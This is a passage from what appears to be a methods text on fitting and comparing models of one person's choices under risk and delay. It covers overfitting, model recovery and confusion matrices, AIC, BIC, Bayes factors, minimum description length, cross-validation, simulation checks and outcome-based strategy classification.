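The loss arises because small errors in the estimates can produce large errors in the predicted choice probabilities. For a person with the median value of each parameter in Wilcox's simulated population, the utilities of the sums 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 1.28 and 1.53. Leaving aside random slips, this person chooses 2 for certain over an even chance of 1 or 3 with probability 0.61. If the fitted utility of 2 is 1.33 instead of 1.28, the predicted probability is 0.87, and if it is 1.23, the prediction is 0.27.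 Wilcox found many errors of this size. Where the true probability of the safe choice was about 0.275, the fitted model predicted 0.5 or more in a quarter of cases and over 0.75 in a tenth.

Overconfident predictions like these lower the log-likelihood of new choices. Over the 3,400 new choices in a simulated data set, the log-likelihood averaged −1,982 for the true probabilities and −2,711 for the fitted ones. Predicting 50 per cent for every choice would have given −2,357, so the correct model, fitted to 100 choices per person, predicted new choices worse on average than chance.

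The simulated people chose at random in 6.5 per cent of trials, and the correct model has a parameter for these slips. When Wilcox dropped the parameter, the model was wrong but predicted better, with the average log-likelihood rising to −2,413. In the real data, dropping it raised the log-likelihood from −2,491 to −2,266, which is better than a coin toss. With so few choices, estimating one more number for each person harmed the predictions more than ignoring a real feature of their behaviour.

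The damage also differed from model to model. In a random preference model, a person draws slightly different utilities for every choice. With the true parameter values, this model would predict its own simulated people's new choices about as well as Wilcox's main model predicts those of its own. After fitting to 100 choices, most of its log-likelihoods lay between −5,164 and −3,248, compared with −3,048 to −2,445 for the main model. Part of the reason may be that one of its three main parameters doesn't affect its predictions for the new problems, so what the 100 choices reveal about that parameter doesn't improve them. A researcher could therefore reject the random preference model for predicting badly even when it describes the person correctly.

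Wilcox also warns that researchers who expect good predictions and get poor ones may wrongly conclude that attitudes to risk are not what distinguishes people, and look for some other difference, such as thinking style. In his simulation that search would be misguided, because the simulated people differed only in their utilities and their consistency. Wilcox believes that differences in thinking are real and important, but he objects to inferring them from a weak correlation that 100 noisy choices would have produced even without them.

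These results come from fitting each person separately by maximum likelihood and using that person's utilities to predict choices over a new set of sums. Predicting choices on more problems of the same kind should be easier, but many studies collect far fewer than 100 choices per person.

### Does the right model win?

A researcher who wants to know which model a person follows needs model recovery instead. This means simulating perhaps 1,000 people from model A and 1,000 from model B, fitting both models to all 2,000, and recording which model is selected for each simulated person. The results go into a table called a confusion matrix.

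Monroe's simulations of expected utility and rank-dependent utility provide the numbers for one. The lottery problems were Hey and Orme's and a newer set by Harrison and Ng, and in the analysis considered here Monroe chose between the models with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares their best fits. Since false positives often exceeded 10 per cent, that is a fair round figure for people who follow expected utility. For the other row, Monroe singles out a rank-dependent person with strong probability weighting, who treats a 10 per cent chance as if it were less than 1 per cent. On Harrison and Ng's problems, the matrix is then roughly this:

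| The person really follows | Classified as expected utility | Classified as rank-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 90% | 10% |
| Rank-dependent utility | 53% | 47% |

Each row starts from the truth and gives the chance of each verdict, so each row adds up to 100 per cent. In a real study the researcher knows the verdict and wants the truth, which means reading down a column. If the two kinds of people are equally common, 47 out of every 57 "rank-dependent" verdicts are right, or 82 per cent. An "expected utility" verdict is right only 63 per cent of the time, because over half of the rank-dependent people end up in that column too. (Some researchers print the matrix the other way round, with the truth along the top, so it is worth checking which direction adds up to 100.)

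Monroe (2019) emphasises in *Statistical Power and the Individual Level Estimation of Risk Preferences* that the mix of people also matters. If a fifth of people are rank-dependent, the same matrix implies that a "rank-dependent" classification is right only 54 per cent of the time.

The choice of statistical test can matter as much as the choice of lotteries. Monroe also ran the analysis with a Wald test, which asks whether the estimated weighting parameters are far enough from the values that mean no weighting, given their uncertainty. These are the chances that the rank-dependent person above passes for an expected-utility user:

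| Lottery set | Wald test | Likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Hey and Orme | 93% | 30% |
| Harrison and Ng | 90% | 53% |

Economists usually aim for a miss rate of no more than 20 per cent, and none of the four comes close. With the Wald test on Harrison and Ng's problems, this person is classified as rank-dependent about 10 per cent of the time. If an expected-utility user is also classified that way 10 per cent of the time, the classification is uninformative. Misses were most frequent, as one would expect, for people with slight weighting, who behave almost exactly as expected utility predicts.

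Monroe concludes that participants must make many more choices, or that researchers must substantially redesign the lottery sets. Researchers could also avoid classifying people at all. In Monroe's 2018 thesis, which estimated how much people gained or lost from their choices, treating everyone as rank-dependent gave more accurate estimates on average than classifying people first. This doesn't contradict the advantage Wilcox found for a model with fewer parameters. Treating everyone as rank-dependent adds a noisy parameter for each person, but it avoids the larger error of giving half the people the wrong model.

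When a method compares more than two models, how often it recognises a model can differ greatly from how often it is right when it picks that model. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of how people learn which of several slot machines pays best, ranging from random responding to a combination of two learning processes with four parameters. In the noisier version of the simulation, the method recognised all of the random responders but only 30 per cent of the four-parameter learners. Yet 97 per cent of the people it classified as four-parameter learners really were, compared with only 54 per cent of those it classified as random responders. With 100 simulated people per model, it would classify about 185 as random responders, and 85 of them would be learners whose choices were too noisy to show it.

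More data help with only some of these errors. According to Poublan-Couzardot, Lecaignard and colleagues (2023), when the sample is small, every model wins about equally often, whichever model is true. Noise, by contrast, favours particular models, so a researcher who collects more noisy data will get the same answer again and may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

### Why 26 choices can beat 675

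Ofir and Landau also checked model recovery for their timing task. They compared four models with three parameters each, simulated 1,250 people from each, and counted how often the true model fitted best. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Model that produced the data | Right with 225 trials | Right with 675 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Church and Gibbon's model | 39% | 52% |
| Wearden's version of it | 48% | 65% |
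| Drift-diffusion model | 59% | 73% |
| Birngruber and colleagues' model | 64% | 80% |

Three times as many trials helped, but even 675 trials misidentified between a fifth and a half of the people.

Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, also compared four models, with only 26 choices per person. Their models have four or five parameters and describe how people choose between payments spread over several years. When they simulated 1,000 people from each model, they identified the correct model more than 87 per cent of the time. Two differences between the studies help to explain the contrast.

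The number of choices needed depends partly on how much the models' predictions differ. In both the drift-diffusion model and Birngruber and colleagues' model, a person says "same" when the felt length of an interval falls between a lower and an upper limit. The only difference is that the noise in felt length grows with the square root of the interval's length in the drift-diffusion model and in proportion to the length in the other. Suppose the limits are 0.31 and 0.49 seconds, and a person's sense of 0.4 seconds has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. For an interval of 0.7 seconds, the drift-diffusion model predicts that the person says "same" 5.5 per cent of the time, and the other model predicts 10.2 per cent. This interval came up 30 times, so the person would say "same" about twice under the first model and about three times under the second. This small difference helps explain why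 the two models were mistaken for each other in 27 to 29 per cent of the simulations.

Scholten and colleagues generated choice problems at random and discarded those for which the two approaches they were comparing made the same prediction, so most of the 26 choices could help tell the approaches apart. For example, a person might choose between 1,000 pounds in two years and two payments of 500 pounds, one after one year and one after three. Anyone who discounts money at a constant positive rate should prefer the two payments. But Scholten and colleagues' preferred model assumes that people weigh the total against how long it takes to arrive, which favours the single payment because the full 1,000 pounds arrives a year sooner.

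The other difference is how noisy the simulated people were. Ofir and Landau drew parameter values from distributions fitted to real participants, whose choices were noisy. Scholten and colleagues drew values from very wide ranges, and most of the resulting people were almost perfectly consistent. They mention in another context that the models' predicted probabilities were often indistinguishable from 0 or 1 on a computer. Their real participants seem to have guessed a fair amount. When Scholten and colleagues added a model of random choice to the comparison, it came second. It became the best-fitting model for more than 70 per cent of the people whom one of the original four models had fitted best, and for a minority of those whom each of the other three had fitted best. The figure of 87 per cent is therefore a good guide to the quality of the problems, but it is probably too high for the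 real participants.

A person's choices can be enough to identify the best model but too few to estimate its parameters precisely. For real participants, 26 choices left a wide range of parameter values plausible, sometimes with several separate peaks. So Scholten and colleagues abandoned individual parameter estimates and pooled the choices of everyone who had the same best model.

#### Reading the real results against the matrix

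A confusion matrix also shows how often other models would fit best even if everyone followed the same one. In Ofir and Landau's study, the drift-diffusion model fitted best for 16 of 34 participants when they judged sounds and for 25 when they judged pictures. If all 34 had followed that model, the confusion matrix for 225 trials implies that it would have fitted best for about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of about three. Both counts are within two standard deviations of 20.

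The matrix also predicts that, if everyone had followed the drift-diffusion model, most of the people better fitted by another model would have been assigned to its near twin, Birngruber and colleagues' model. Ofir and Landau found no clear order among the other three models. This is a reason to suspect that some participants really did something different, but the evidence is weak with only 34 people.

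### Better problems instead of more of them

The value of a problem for telling two models apart can be measured by how much it raises the true model's log-likelihood above the other's, on average. For the person in the timing example, the whole session of 225 trials gives the drift-diffusion model an expected lead of about 1.8 over its twin, and refitting the twin would shrink even that. Now take two strategies with an error rate of 0.1 that predict opposite answers to a single problem. The expected lead of the true strategy after that one choice is

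$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.76$$

So one well-chosen problem can be worth a whole session of badly chosen ones.

Random problems waste choices in the same way. Suppose take-the-best and equal weighting agree on nine out of ten problems, and people have an error rate of 0.3. A researcher who draws 60 problems at random will get about six diagnostic ones, on which the strategies disagree, and will assign 16 per cent of people to the wrong strategy, counting half of the ties as mistakes. Using 20 diagnostic problems instead would reduce that to 3 per cent. A researcher would need 200 random problems to do as well.

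The number of diagnostic items needed rises steeply with the error rate. To misclassify no more than about 5 per cent of people, a study needs 3 items per person when the error rate is 0.1, 7 when it is 0.2, 15 when it is 0.3 and about 65 when it is 0.4. These numbers are for distinguishing a single pair of strategies. Five candidate strategies form ten pairs, and an item that separates one pair may not separate another.

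A researcher can list every problem the experiment could use, work out what each strategy predicts for it, and rank the problems by how far apart the predictions are. If the ranking averages over all pairs of strategies, the top problems may fail to separate some pair, so each pair needs a separate check. When two strategies predict the same choice on every problem, response times or people's confidence in their answers may still distinguish them.

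Besides trying participants' patience, adding trials may change how they choose. Wilcox notes that in several experiments people drifted towards safer choices as they repeated the problems, probably because they became slightly less erratic. A person may therefore change over a long series of trials, but the models that Wilcox compares assume that the person stays the same. Using only diagnostic problems may also change behaviour, because such problems may be rare in ordinary life and a person who sees nothing else may adopt a strategy that he or she would seldom use outside the laboratory.

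With models like expected utility, a problem is informative only about some people. A choice between a sure 5 dollars and an even chance of 15 helps estimate *r* for someone whose *r* is near 0.63, because that person is nearly indifferent between the two. People with an *r* of 0.2 or 0.3 will nearly always take the 5 dollars, so the problem barely distinguishes them. Since the researcher doesn't know anyone's *r* beforehand, a fixed list of problems always includes many that reveal little about a given person.

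### Letting people divide a budget

One way round this is to ask for an amount instead of a choice between two options. Suppose Anna has 10 dollars to divide between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which of them pays out. Account A returns what she put in, and account B returns 1.50 for every dollar. If she follows expected utility, the share of the money that she should put into B is

$$s = \frac{1.5^{\,r/(1-r)}}{1 + 1.5^{\,r/(1-r)}}$$

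She puts in 5.43 dollars if *r* is 0.3, exactly 6 dollars if it is 0.5, and 7.20 dollars if it is 0.7. A single allocation therefore suggests a particular *r*, whereas a choice between two lotteries would only show on which side of some threshold her *r* probably lies.

People do not allocate money with perfect precision, so the advantage of an allocation over a choice depends on how much their allocations vary. Suppose Anna's allocation has a standard deviation of one dollar, and her β in choices between lotteries is 3. If her *r* is 0.63, the choice between the sure 5 dollars and the gamble is ideal for estimating it, and one allocation estimates it about as precisely as two such choices. If her *r* is 0.3, one allocation estimates it about as precisely as 16 of those choices.

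A budget also gives people more room to show that they are not following the model. Ben may split the money evenly without thinking about the returns. The formula gives an even split at *r* = 0, so fitting expected utility to his answer will make him look distinctly risk averse. A single allocation cannot reveal this, and neither can several that differ only in their returns, because at *r* = 0 the even split is optimal whatever the returns are. The researcher also has to vary something else, such as the odds of the coin. A person who follows expected utility would then move money towards the account more likely to pay out, while Ben would still put 5 dollars in each.

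## How should competing models of one person be compared?

Even in a well-designed experiment, the more flexible of two models will usually fit a person's choices better, so the researcher needs a rule for how much better it must fit to be preferred. Statisticians have proposed several rules, which can select different models for the same person.

Suppose Anna meets 20 similar gambles and takes 14 of them. One model treats her as indifferent, with a probability of 0.5 of taking each gamble and no parameters to fit. Another model makes that probability a parameter, and its best-fitting value is 0.7. The extra parameter raises the log-likelihood from −13.863 to −12.217, a gain of 1.65. Whether that gain justifies the extra parameter depends on the method used to compare the models.

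### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test doubles the gain in log-likelihood:

$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{larger}} - \ln L_{\text{smaller}})$$

If the smaller model is true and the record is long, Λ follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. With one extra parameter, Λ exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so researchers usually accept the parameter only if Λ is above that value. Anna's Λ is 3.29, so the researcher keeps the indifferent model.

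The test applies only to nested models, where fixing some parameters of the larger model gives the smaller one. Expected utility is nested in rank-dependent utility, but neither take-the-best nor equal weighting is nested in the other. The test also limits only how often a useless parameter is accepted. With few observations, it can very often miss useful parameters, as it missed strong probability weighting in Monroe's simulations.

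### AIC and its small-sample correction

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, takes the fitted log-likelihood and charges a fixed price for each of the model's *k* parameters:

$$AIC = -2\ln L + 2k$$

The model with the lowest AIC is preferred. AIC penalises each parameter because fitting makes a model look better on the choices it was fitted to than it will be on new ones. On average, fitting one useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the old choices about half a unit above its value under the true model, and lowers the log-likelihood of new choices about half a unit below it. The fitted log-likelihood therefore overstates the log-likelihood of new choices by about one unit per parameter. AIC subtracts one unit for each of the *k* parameters and multiplies the result by −2, which makes the penalty 2*k*.

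Aho et al. (2017) explain this using Kullback–Leibler information, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from those of the process that produced the data. As the sample grows, AIC selects the candidate that predicts best, whether or not any candidate is true. For Anna, AIC is 26.4 for the fitted probability and 27.7 for indifference, so the lower value favours keeping the extra parameter.

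The one-unit figure holds for long records. In short ones the estimates stray further, and a corrected version adds to the penalty:

$$AIC_c = AIC + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

The small-sample correction adds 1.5 to the penalty for a three-parameter model fitted to 20 choices, but only 0.25 with 100 choices. Statisticians derived it for regression with normally distributed errors, so it is only a rule of thumb for yes-or-no choices.

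### BIC

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, makes the price of a parameter depend on the number of observations *n*:

$$BIC = -2\ln L + k\ln n$$

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values that the model allowed beforehand. As the number of choices *n* grows, the range of values that fit them well narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the model allowed a wide range, a larger share of its values then fit poorly, and the average falls further below the best fit. On the log scale, this gap grows as half of ln *n* per parameter.

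With 20 choices, ln *n* is 3.0, so BIC is 27.4 for the fitted probability and 27.7 for indifference, which narrowly favours keeping the extra parameter.

### How often does a useless parameter look useful?

Suppose the smaller model is true, so the extra parameter can only fit noise. AIC still favours the larger model whenever Λ exceeds 2, which happens with a probability of 15.7 per cent under the chi-square distribution. This probability is the same for 20 choices as for 20,000, because neither the penalty nor the size of chance gains depends on the number of choices. In a study of 100 people who all follow the smaller model, AIC will therefore wrongly favour the larger model for about 16 of them.

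With BIC, the researcher accepts the parameter when Λ exceeds ln *n*. If the person really is indifferent, as the simpler model of Anna assumes, this becomes rarer as the number of observations grows. The table compares these approximations with the exact probabilities for such a person.

| Choices | AIC, approximation | AIC, exact | BIC, approximation | BIC, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.7% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
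| 100 | 15.7% | 13.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

With 20 choices the chi-square approximation is rough, partly because a count can only be a whole number. Thirteen gambles out of 20 give a Λ of 1.83 and fourteen give 3.29. The thresholds for AIC (2) and BIC (3.0) both lie between these values, so the two criteria select the same model for every possible record. The approximation also assumes that an estimate can fall on either side of the true value. A parameter for random slips cannot fall below zero, so if a person never slips, the best estimate is zero in about half of all samples. AIC then accepts the parameter only about 8 per cent of the time. The error rate can also be too high, as it was for Monroe's likelihood-ratio test, which exceeded its nominal 5 per cent. A researcher can find the actual rate for a given experiment by model recovery.

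The error rate of AIC also changes with the number of extra parameters. It is 13.5 per cent when two useless parameters are added at once and 2.9 per cent when ten are. This is one reason Cheng and Sterner caution that AIC and BIC, though closely related to the likelihood-ratio test, provide no general procedure for controlling error rates. Trying several extensions one at a time raises the rate. If a researcher compares expected utility with four extensions, each adding one useless parameter that improves the fit by chance, independently of the others, AIC will favour at least one extension for about half of the people.

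#### When a real difference disappears

A stricter penalty reduces these false alarms but misses more of the real differences. Suppose Anna mildly prefers the gambles and takes each with a probability of 0.6. With 100 choices, AIC detects her preference if she takes at least 58 gambles, which has a 70 per cent chance of happening. BIC requires at least 61, which has a 46 per cent chance, so it would describe about 54 of 100 people just like her as indifferent. With 300 choices, BIC would detect the preference 87 per cent of the time. With 20 choices, either criterion would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

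This example matches the two criteria's reputation among modellers. According to *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer on models of learning, BIC is sometimes too conservative, while AIC tends to select overly complex models.

Evans (2019), in *Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods in inferences about choice*, tested this on a larger scale with a model of quick decisions, in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold. He simulated 2,500 people who each made 300 decisions in each of two conditions. The speed of the build-up, the threshold, both or neither could differ between the conditions, and he used nine methods to identify which differed. When both differed by a moderate or large amount, every method was nearly always right. But AIC and related methods often found differences that did not exist, while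 BIC and the Bayes factor often missed small real ones.

With only 30 or 100 trials per condition, BIC and the Bayes factor almost never detected the small differences. AIC did slightly better, but still worse than picking one of the four possibilities at random. With 900 trials, AIC detected nearly all of them but also raised some false alarms. So no criterion makes up for too few trials, and the choice of criterion depends partly on whether it is worse to miss a real difference or to report a false one. A researcher who wants to claim that Ben differs from everyone else has more reason to worry about false alarms.

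### The Bayes factor and its prior

BIC is a shortcut to the Bayes factor, which a researcher can also compute directly. For Anna it is

$$BF = \frac{\int p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{p(\text{data}\mid 0.5)}$$

where *p*(θ) is the prior, the weight that the model gives to each possible probability θ before seeing the data. The best-fitting value, 0.7, makes her choices 5.2 times as probable as indifference does. But the model did not predict 0.7 in advance. If its prior spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 1, it also bet on values such as 0.1, which make her choices almost impossible, and the average over all values is only 1.3 times the probability under indifference.

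The Bayes factor for the same 14 gambles depends on the prior. If the theory predicts that people like Anna take between 50 and 80 per cent of such gambles, and the prior is uniform over that range, the Bayes factor is 3.7, which is above the usual threshold of 3. If the prior covers only 45 to 55 per cent, the Bayes factor is about 1.1, because the model then makes almost the same predictions as indifference.

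Evans varied the prior in the same way. On the scale he used, the small simulated differences between conditions were about 0.15 for speed and 0.06 for the threshold. With a prior spread of 10, the Bayes factor misidentified nearly every person for whom speed and threshold both differed. A spread of 0.1 gave the most balanced results, and a spread of 0.01 produced many false alarms.

Defenders of the Bayes factor regard the prior as part of the theory, since a theory that predicts a narrow range deserves more credit when the data fall there. This argument is good if the range comes from the theory or from earlier experiments. But if a researcher picks a wide prior merely to appear neutral, its width can determine whether Anna counts as different, so it is more honest to report the Bayes factor for several reasonable priors.

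The integral is also hard to compute for most models of behaviour. Evans used two established algorithms for it, which agreed very often but not always. In his simulations, BIC did about as well as either and needed a small fraction of the computation.

### Minimum description length

AIC and BIC measure flexibility by counting parameters, which can mislead. Dubova and others cite an extreme case in their 2025 review of the value of simplicity: a nonlinear model with one parameter that can produce anything from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant.

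The minimum description length principle measures flexibility by what a model can fit. The idea comes from data compression: the better a model predicts a record, the fewer bits it takes to write that record down. One version, normalised maximum likelihood, divides the model's best fit to the actual data by the sum of its best fits to every data set that the experiment could have produced:

$$NML = \frac{L(\text{data}\mid\hat\theta)}{\sum_{\text{all possible data}} L(\text{data}'\mid\hat\theta')}$$

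A model that could have fitted almost any choices has a large sum, so its fit to Anna's choices counts for little. Under indifference, her 20 choices take 20 bits, one per choice. The fitted probability of 0.7 reduces this to 17.6 bits, but that model's sum of 6.29 adds 2.7 bits. The total is 20.3 bits, so indifference gives the shorter description.

If the fitted probability is restricted to values between 0.5 and 0.8, the model still has one parameter, so its AIC and BIC penalties are unchanged. But the sum falls to 2.15, because the restricted model cannot fit someone who avoids gambles. The total is 18.7 bits, which is now lower than the total for indifference.

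*Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes* shows a simple mathematical relation between normalised maximum likelihood and the Bayes factor, which helps explain why they often agree. They can disagree when the competing models overlap, and normalised maximum likelihood apparently does worse in those cases. For instance, a weighted sum of cues overlaps with take-the-best because some sets of weights reproduce take-the-best exactly. The paper usually suggests deleting the shared cases from the larger model.

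Computing the sum is the main obstacle. If Anna faces 20 different problems, there are about a million possible records, and the researcher would have to fit the model to each. With 60 problems there are more than a billion billion, so in practice researchers need approximations.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation replaces the penalty with a direct test. The researcher divides a person's choices into parts, called folds, fits the model to all but one of them, scores its predictions for the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test. If each fold is a single choice, the score is

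$$CV = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(c_t \mid \hat\theta_{-t})$$

where $\hat\theta_{-t}$ is the estimate from all the choices except the one on trial *t*. When the researcher leaves out one of the gambles that Anna took, the other 19 choices give an estimate of 13/19. When the researcher leaves out one that she refused, they give 14/19. Each prediction is therefore slightly worse than the full fit would make it. The total is −13.32, against −13.86 for indifference, so the fitted probability wins.

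The methods thus set different hurdles for the same gain of 1.65:

| Method | Gain needed for Anna's record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.00 | Fitted probability |
| Corrected AIC | 1.11 | Fitted probability |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.11 | Fitted probability |
| Bayes factor, all probabilities equally likely | 1.39 | Fitted probability |
| BIC | 1.50 | Fitted probability |
| Minimum description length | 1.84 | Indifferent |
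| Likelihood-ratio test at 5 per cent | 1.92 | Indifferent |

Naming only the winning model doesn't show how close some of these comparisons are. A researcher can instead turn the criteria into weights that add up to 1, by computing exp(−AIC/2) or exp(−BIC/2) for each model and dividing by the total. The fitted-probability model gets a weight of 0.66 under AIC and 0.54 under BIC. In Evans's simulations, the selected model tended to have a higher weight when it was the right one than when it was a wrong one.

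#### What cross-validation does not protect against

Cross-validation guards against overfitting without requiring a parameter count or a prior. It is less good at confirming that a simple model is right. If the simple model is right, the flexible model's estimate approaches the simple model's fixed value as the record grows, and the two then predict new choices equally well. If Anna took exactly half of the gambles, leave-one-out cross-validation would favour indifference by 1.08 units after 20 choices and by 1.02 after 100, so five times as many choices would not strengthen the case for indifference. In long records, cross-validation behaves like AIC and accepts an unnecessary parameter about as often.

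A few held-out choices also give a noisy score. Suppose Anna's true probability is 0.7, and one model predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.6. The wrong model scores better on ten held-out choices 35 per cent of the time. Even if the researcher adds up the scores from all ten folds of a 100-choice record, the wrong model scores better about 16 per cent of the time.

Folds can share information too. In Peterson and colleagues' study, participants answered 60 problems five times each. If a researcher splits one participant's choices into tenths at random, the fitting data will include other answers to the same problem for nearly every held-out choice. A model that memorised how often the person gambled on each problem could then score well but predict nothing about a new problem. To test prediction on new problems, the researcher has to hold out whole problems, with all their repetitions.

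Wilson and Collins write that cross-validation is not always possible, because samples can be small and the trials in learning tasks depend on each other. For example, Anna's choice on trial 41 depends on what she learned on trial 40, so removing trial 40 changes what the model should predict for trial 41.

Picking the best of many cross-validated scores is a kind of fitting. Suppose ten models predict Anna equally well and chance moves each score independently. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The winner's score then overstates how well it predicts, and chance alone determined which model won. An unbiased estimate of how well the winner predicts requires choices used in neither fitting nor selection, and few researchers can set these aside from a record of 60.

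### Does the winner behave like the person?

All the methods so far rank the candidates against each other, so one candidate always comes first. In the simulation by Moshagen and Hilbig, this misclassified most users of a strategy that was not among the candidates, until the researchers also checked whether each candidate fitted the data at all.

Their test compares observed counts *O* with the counts *E* that a strategy predicts:

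$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E}$$

Suppose a person answers 30 problems of each of three types and departs from take-the-best on 3 of the first type, 15 of the second and 3 of the third. Take-the-best with a constant error rate predicts 7 departures on each type. G² is then 17.2, above the 5 per cent critical value of 5.99, so the researcher rejects take-the-best before comparing it with any other model.

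With only five problems of each type, the same proportions would give a G² of 2.9, and take-the-best would pass. The chi-square limit is also unreliable with so few choices, so Moshagen and Hilbig recommend a parametric bootstrap. This simulates many people who do use the strategy, with the fitted error rate, and checks how often their G² is as large as the real person's. The bootstrap corrects the limit but adds no evidence about which strategy the person used. Moshagen and Hilbig also stress that a model which passes is only a candidate, since others may fit equally well.

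#### Prediction one step ahead and simulation from scratch

A model can predict a person's choices well without being able to generate similar choices when simulated. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, compare this with forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. The forecast is often right, but it doesn't explain how weather works and could not simulate a realistic year of weather.

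Palminteri and colleagues illustrate the point with a task in which one of two symbols pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the symbols swap roles after 15 trials. They simulated the choices of a learner who gradually updates the value of each symbol, then fitted two cruder models, one that tends to repeat the last choice whatever happened and one that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. The repetition model had the higher likelihood, although it ignores rewards. The likelihood scores each prediction given what the learner actually did on the trial before, and because the learner's choices tracked the rewards, the repetition model could predict them well by copying the previous one. When the fitted models had to make all their own choices, the repetition model failed completely to follow the swap.

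They therefore recommend simulating each candidate model twice. Before the experiment, simulations over a wide range of parameter values show whether the models would behave differently. After fitting, simulations with each person's estimated parameters show whether the winning model reproduces the behaviour the study set out to explain. Ideally, the other models fail to reproduce it. In their survey of about 300 studies in leading journals, up to 82 per cent of those that used computational models reported no such simulation.

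A model's average likelihood per trial does not show whether it describes a person correctly. Wilson and Collins simulated two learners in a task where the correct one of three actions depends on which of three pictures appears. One learner uses the pictures, while the other ignores them and chooses much more consistently. A model that uses the pictures gave a higher likelihood to the choices of the learner who ignored them than to those of the learner it correctly described, because consistent choices are easier to predict. Simulating the model with the parameters fitted to the learner who ignored the pictures exposed the mistake, because the model learned the task better than that learner had.

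Any model that gives Anna a fitted probability of 0.7 will produce about 14 gambles in 20, because the researcher fitted it to do so. A useful check tests something the researcher did not fit, such as what she does after losing. Suppose she lost seven times and took the next gamble after only two of those losses. A constant probability of 0.7 would produce two or fewer out of seven only 3 per cent of the time, which suggests that losses affect her choices and the model leaves this out. The researcher should choose the check beforehand, since anyone who looks at enough features of 20 choices will find one that looks strange.

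The result also depends on which behaviour the researcher checks. In another simulation by Palminteri and colleagues, a standard learning model reproduced the swap, but a model based on past choices did not. The model based on past choices still had the higher likelihood, because it captured how strongly successive choices depended on each other and the learning model did not. Each model failed one check, so the sensible conclusion was that neither was right.

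### Do simpler models deserve preference?

AIC, BIC and the other criteria all favour the simpler of two models that fit equally well. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) question whether scientists should keep treating simplicity as a virtue in itself.

Dubova and colleagues separate two meanings of simplicity. A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or mental steps, or because it is constrained and can fit only a narrow range of data. A model with several components can still be highly constrained. Take-the-best specifies an order of search, a stopping rule and a rule for choosing, but it has almost no flexibility once the order is fixed. A weighted sum has a single step, yet its free weights let it fit many more patterns of choice. The penalties in this section concern constraint. Dubova and colleagues add that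 criteria such as AIC are arguably meant mainly to improve predictive accuracy, and that their preference for simplicity is a by-product.

They make two main arguments against a general preference for simple models. First, if the simplifying assumptions are wrong, the model cannot capture the real pattern however much data is available, and it may suggest patterns that do not exist. Moshagen and Hilbig's wrongly classified people are an example. Second, adding parameters does not always worsen prediction. In double descent, prediction error rises as parameters are added, then falls again once there are far more parameters than data points. In their illustration, the true curve is a polynomial of degree three. Fits of degree three and degree one thousand both predict well, while a fit of degree twenty predicts badly. Countless curves of degree one thousand pass through all the points, but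 the fitting procedure tends to produce a smooth one.

Double descent does not justify adding parameters to models of one person's choices. These models typically have two to five parameters fitted to a few dozen noisy observations, a range in which extra parameters usually make predictions worse. Their parameters also have meanings, and a researcher who wants to know Anna's *r* learns little from a thousand-parameter model that predicts her choices well. The same paper notes open questions about how well such large models generalise to entirely new settings.

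The paper's more relevant argument here is that people differ in many ways that nobody measures, and psychological data often show only coarse patterns such as straight-line trends. These patterns reflect the limits of the data and don't show that the mind is simple. If BIC selects equal weighting for Ben after 30 choices, he may really count cues, or he may do something more intricate that can't be detected from 30 choices. Similarly, Wilcox's model without random slips forecast better but was the worse description.

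Dubova and colleagues suggest sometimes fitting a very flexible model first and then using it to build a simpler one. Psychologists have done this with the Moral Machine data, a collection of people's judgements about moral dilemmas. They used structure they found with the flexible model to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. But that model was trained on about 40 million decisions by many people, so someone studying Anna can use this approach only if they include other people's choices as well as hers.

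## How is a decision strategy identified from a short series of choices?

A researcher who has a few dozen of Anna's choices, and nobody else's, cannot discover her strategy from scratch. The researcher can instead list the strategies she might plausibly use and find out which one best explains her choices. Bröder and Schiffer published a method for this in 2003, and many later methods extend it. Psychologists call this approach outcome-based strategy classification because it uses only people's choices, not which cues they looked at or how they explained themselves.

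### The method on ten choices

The researcher first works out which option each strategy predicts on every problem. Where a strategy cannot separate the options, the prediction is a guess. For each strategy, the researcher then takes the problems with a definite prediction and calculates the share on which the person chose the other option. This share is the strategy's error rate, ε. If the person agreed with the strategy on *m* problems and departed from it on *d*, and the strategy predicted a guess on another *g*, the likelihood is

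$$L = (1-\varepsilon)^m\,\varepsilon^d\,0.5^g$$

The candidates should also include a guessing model, which assigns every choice a probability of one half and has no free parameters. Without it, a person who answered at random would still be assigned a strategy. The researcher then corrects each model's fit for its number of parameters, usually with BIC, and assigns the person to the model with the best score.

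In an example from *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009), a person makes ten choices, of which six match take-the-best and eight match equal weighting. The error rates are therefore 0.4 for take-the-best and 0.2 for equal weighting.

| Model | Error rate | Likelihood of the ten choices | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 0.2 | 0.0067 | 12.3 |
| Guessing | 0.5, fixed | 0.00098 | 13.9 |
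| Take-the-best | 0.4 | 0.0012 | 15.8 |

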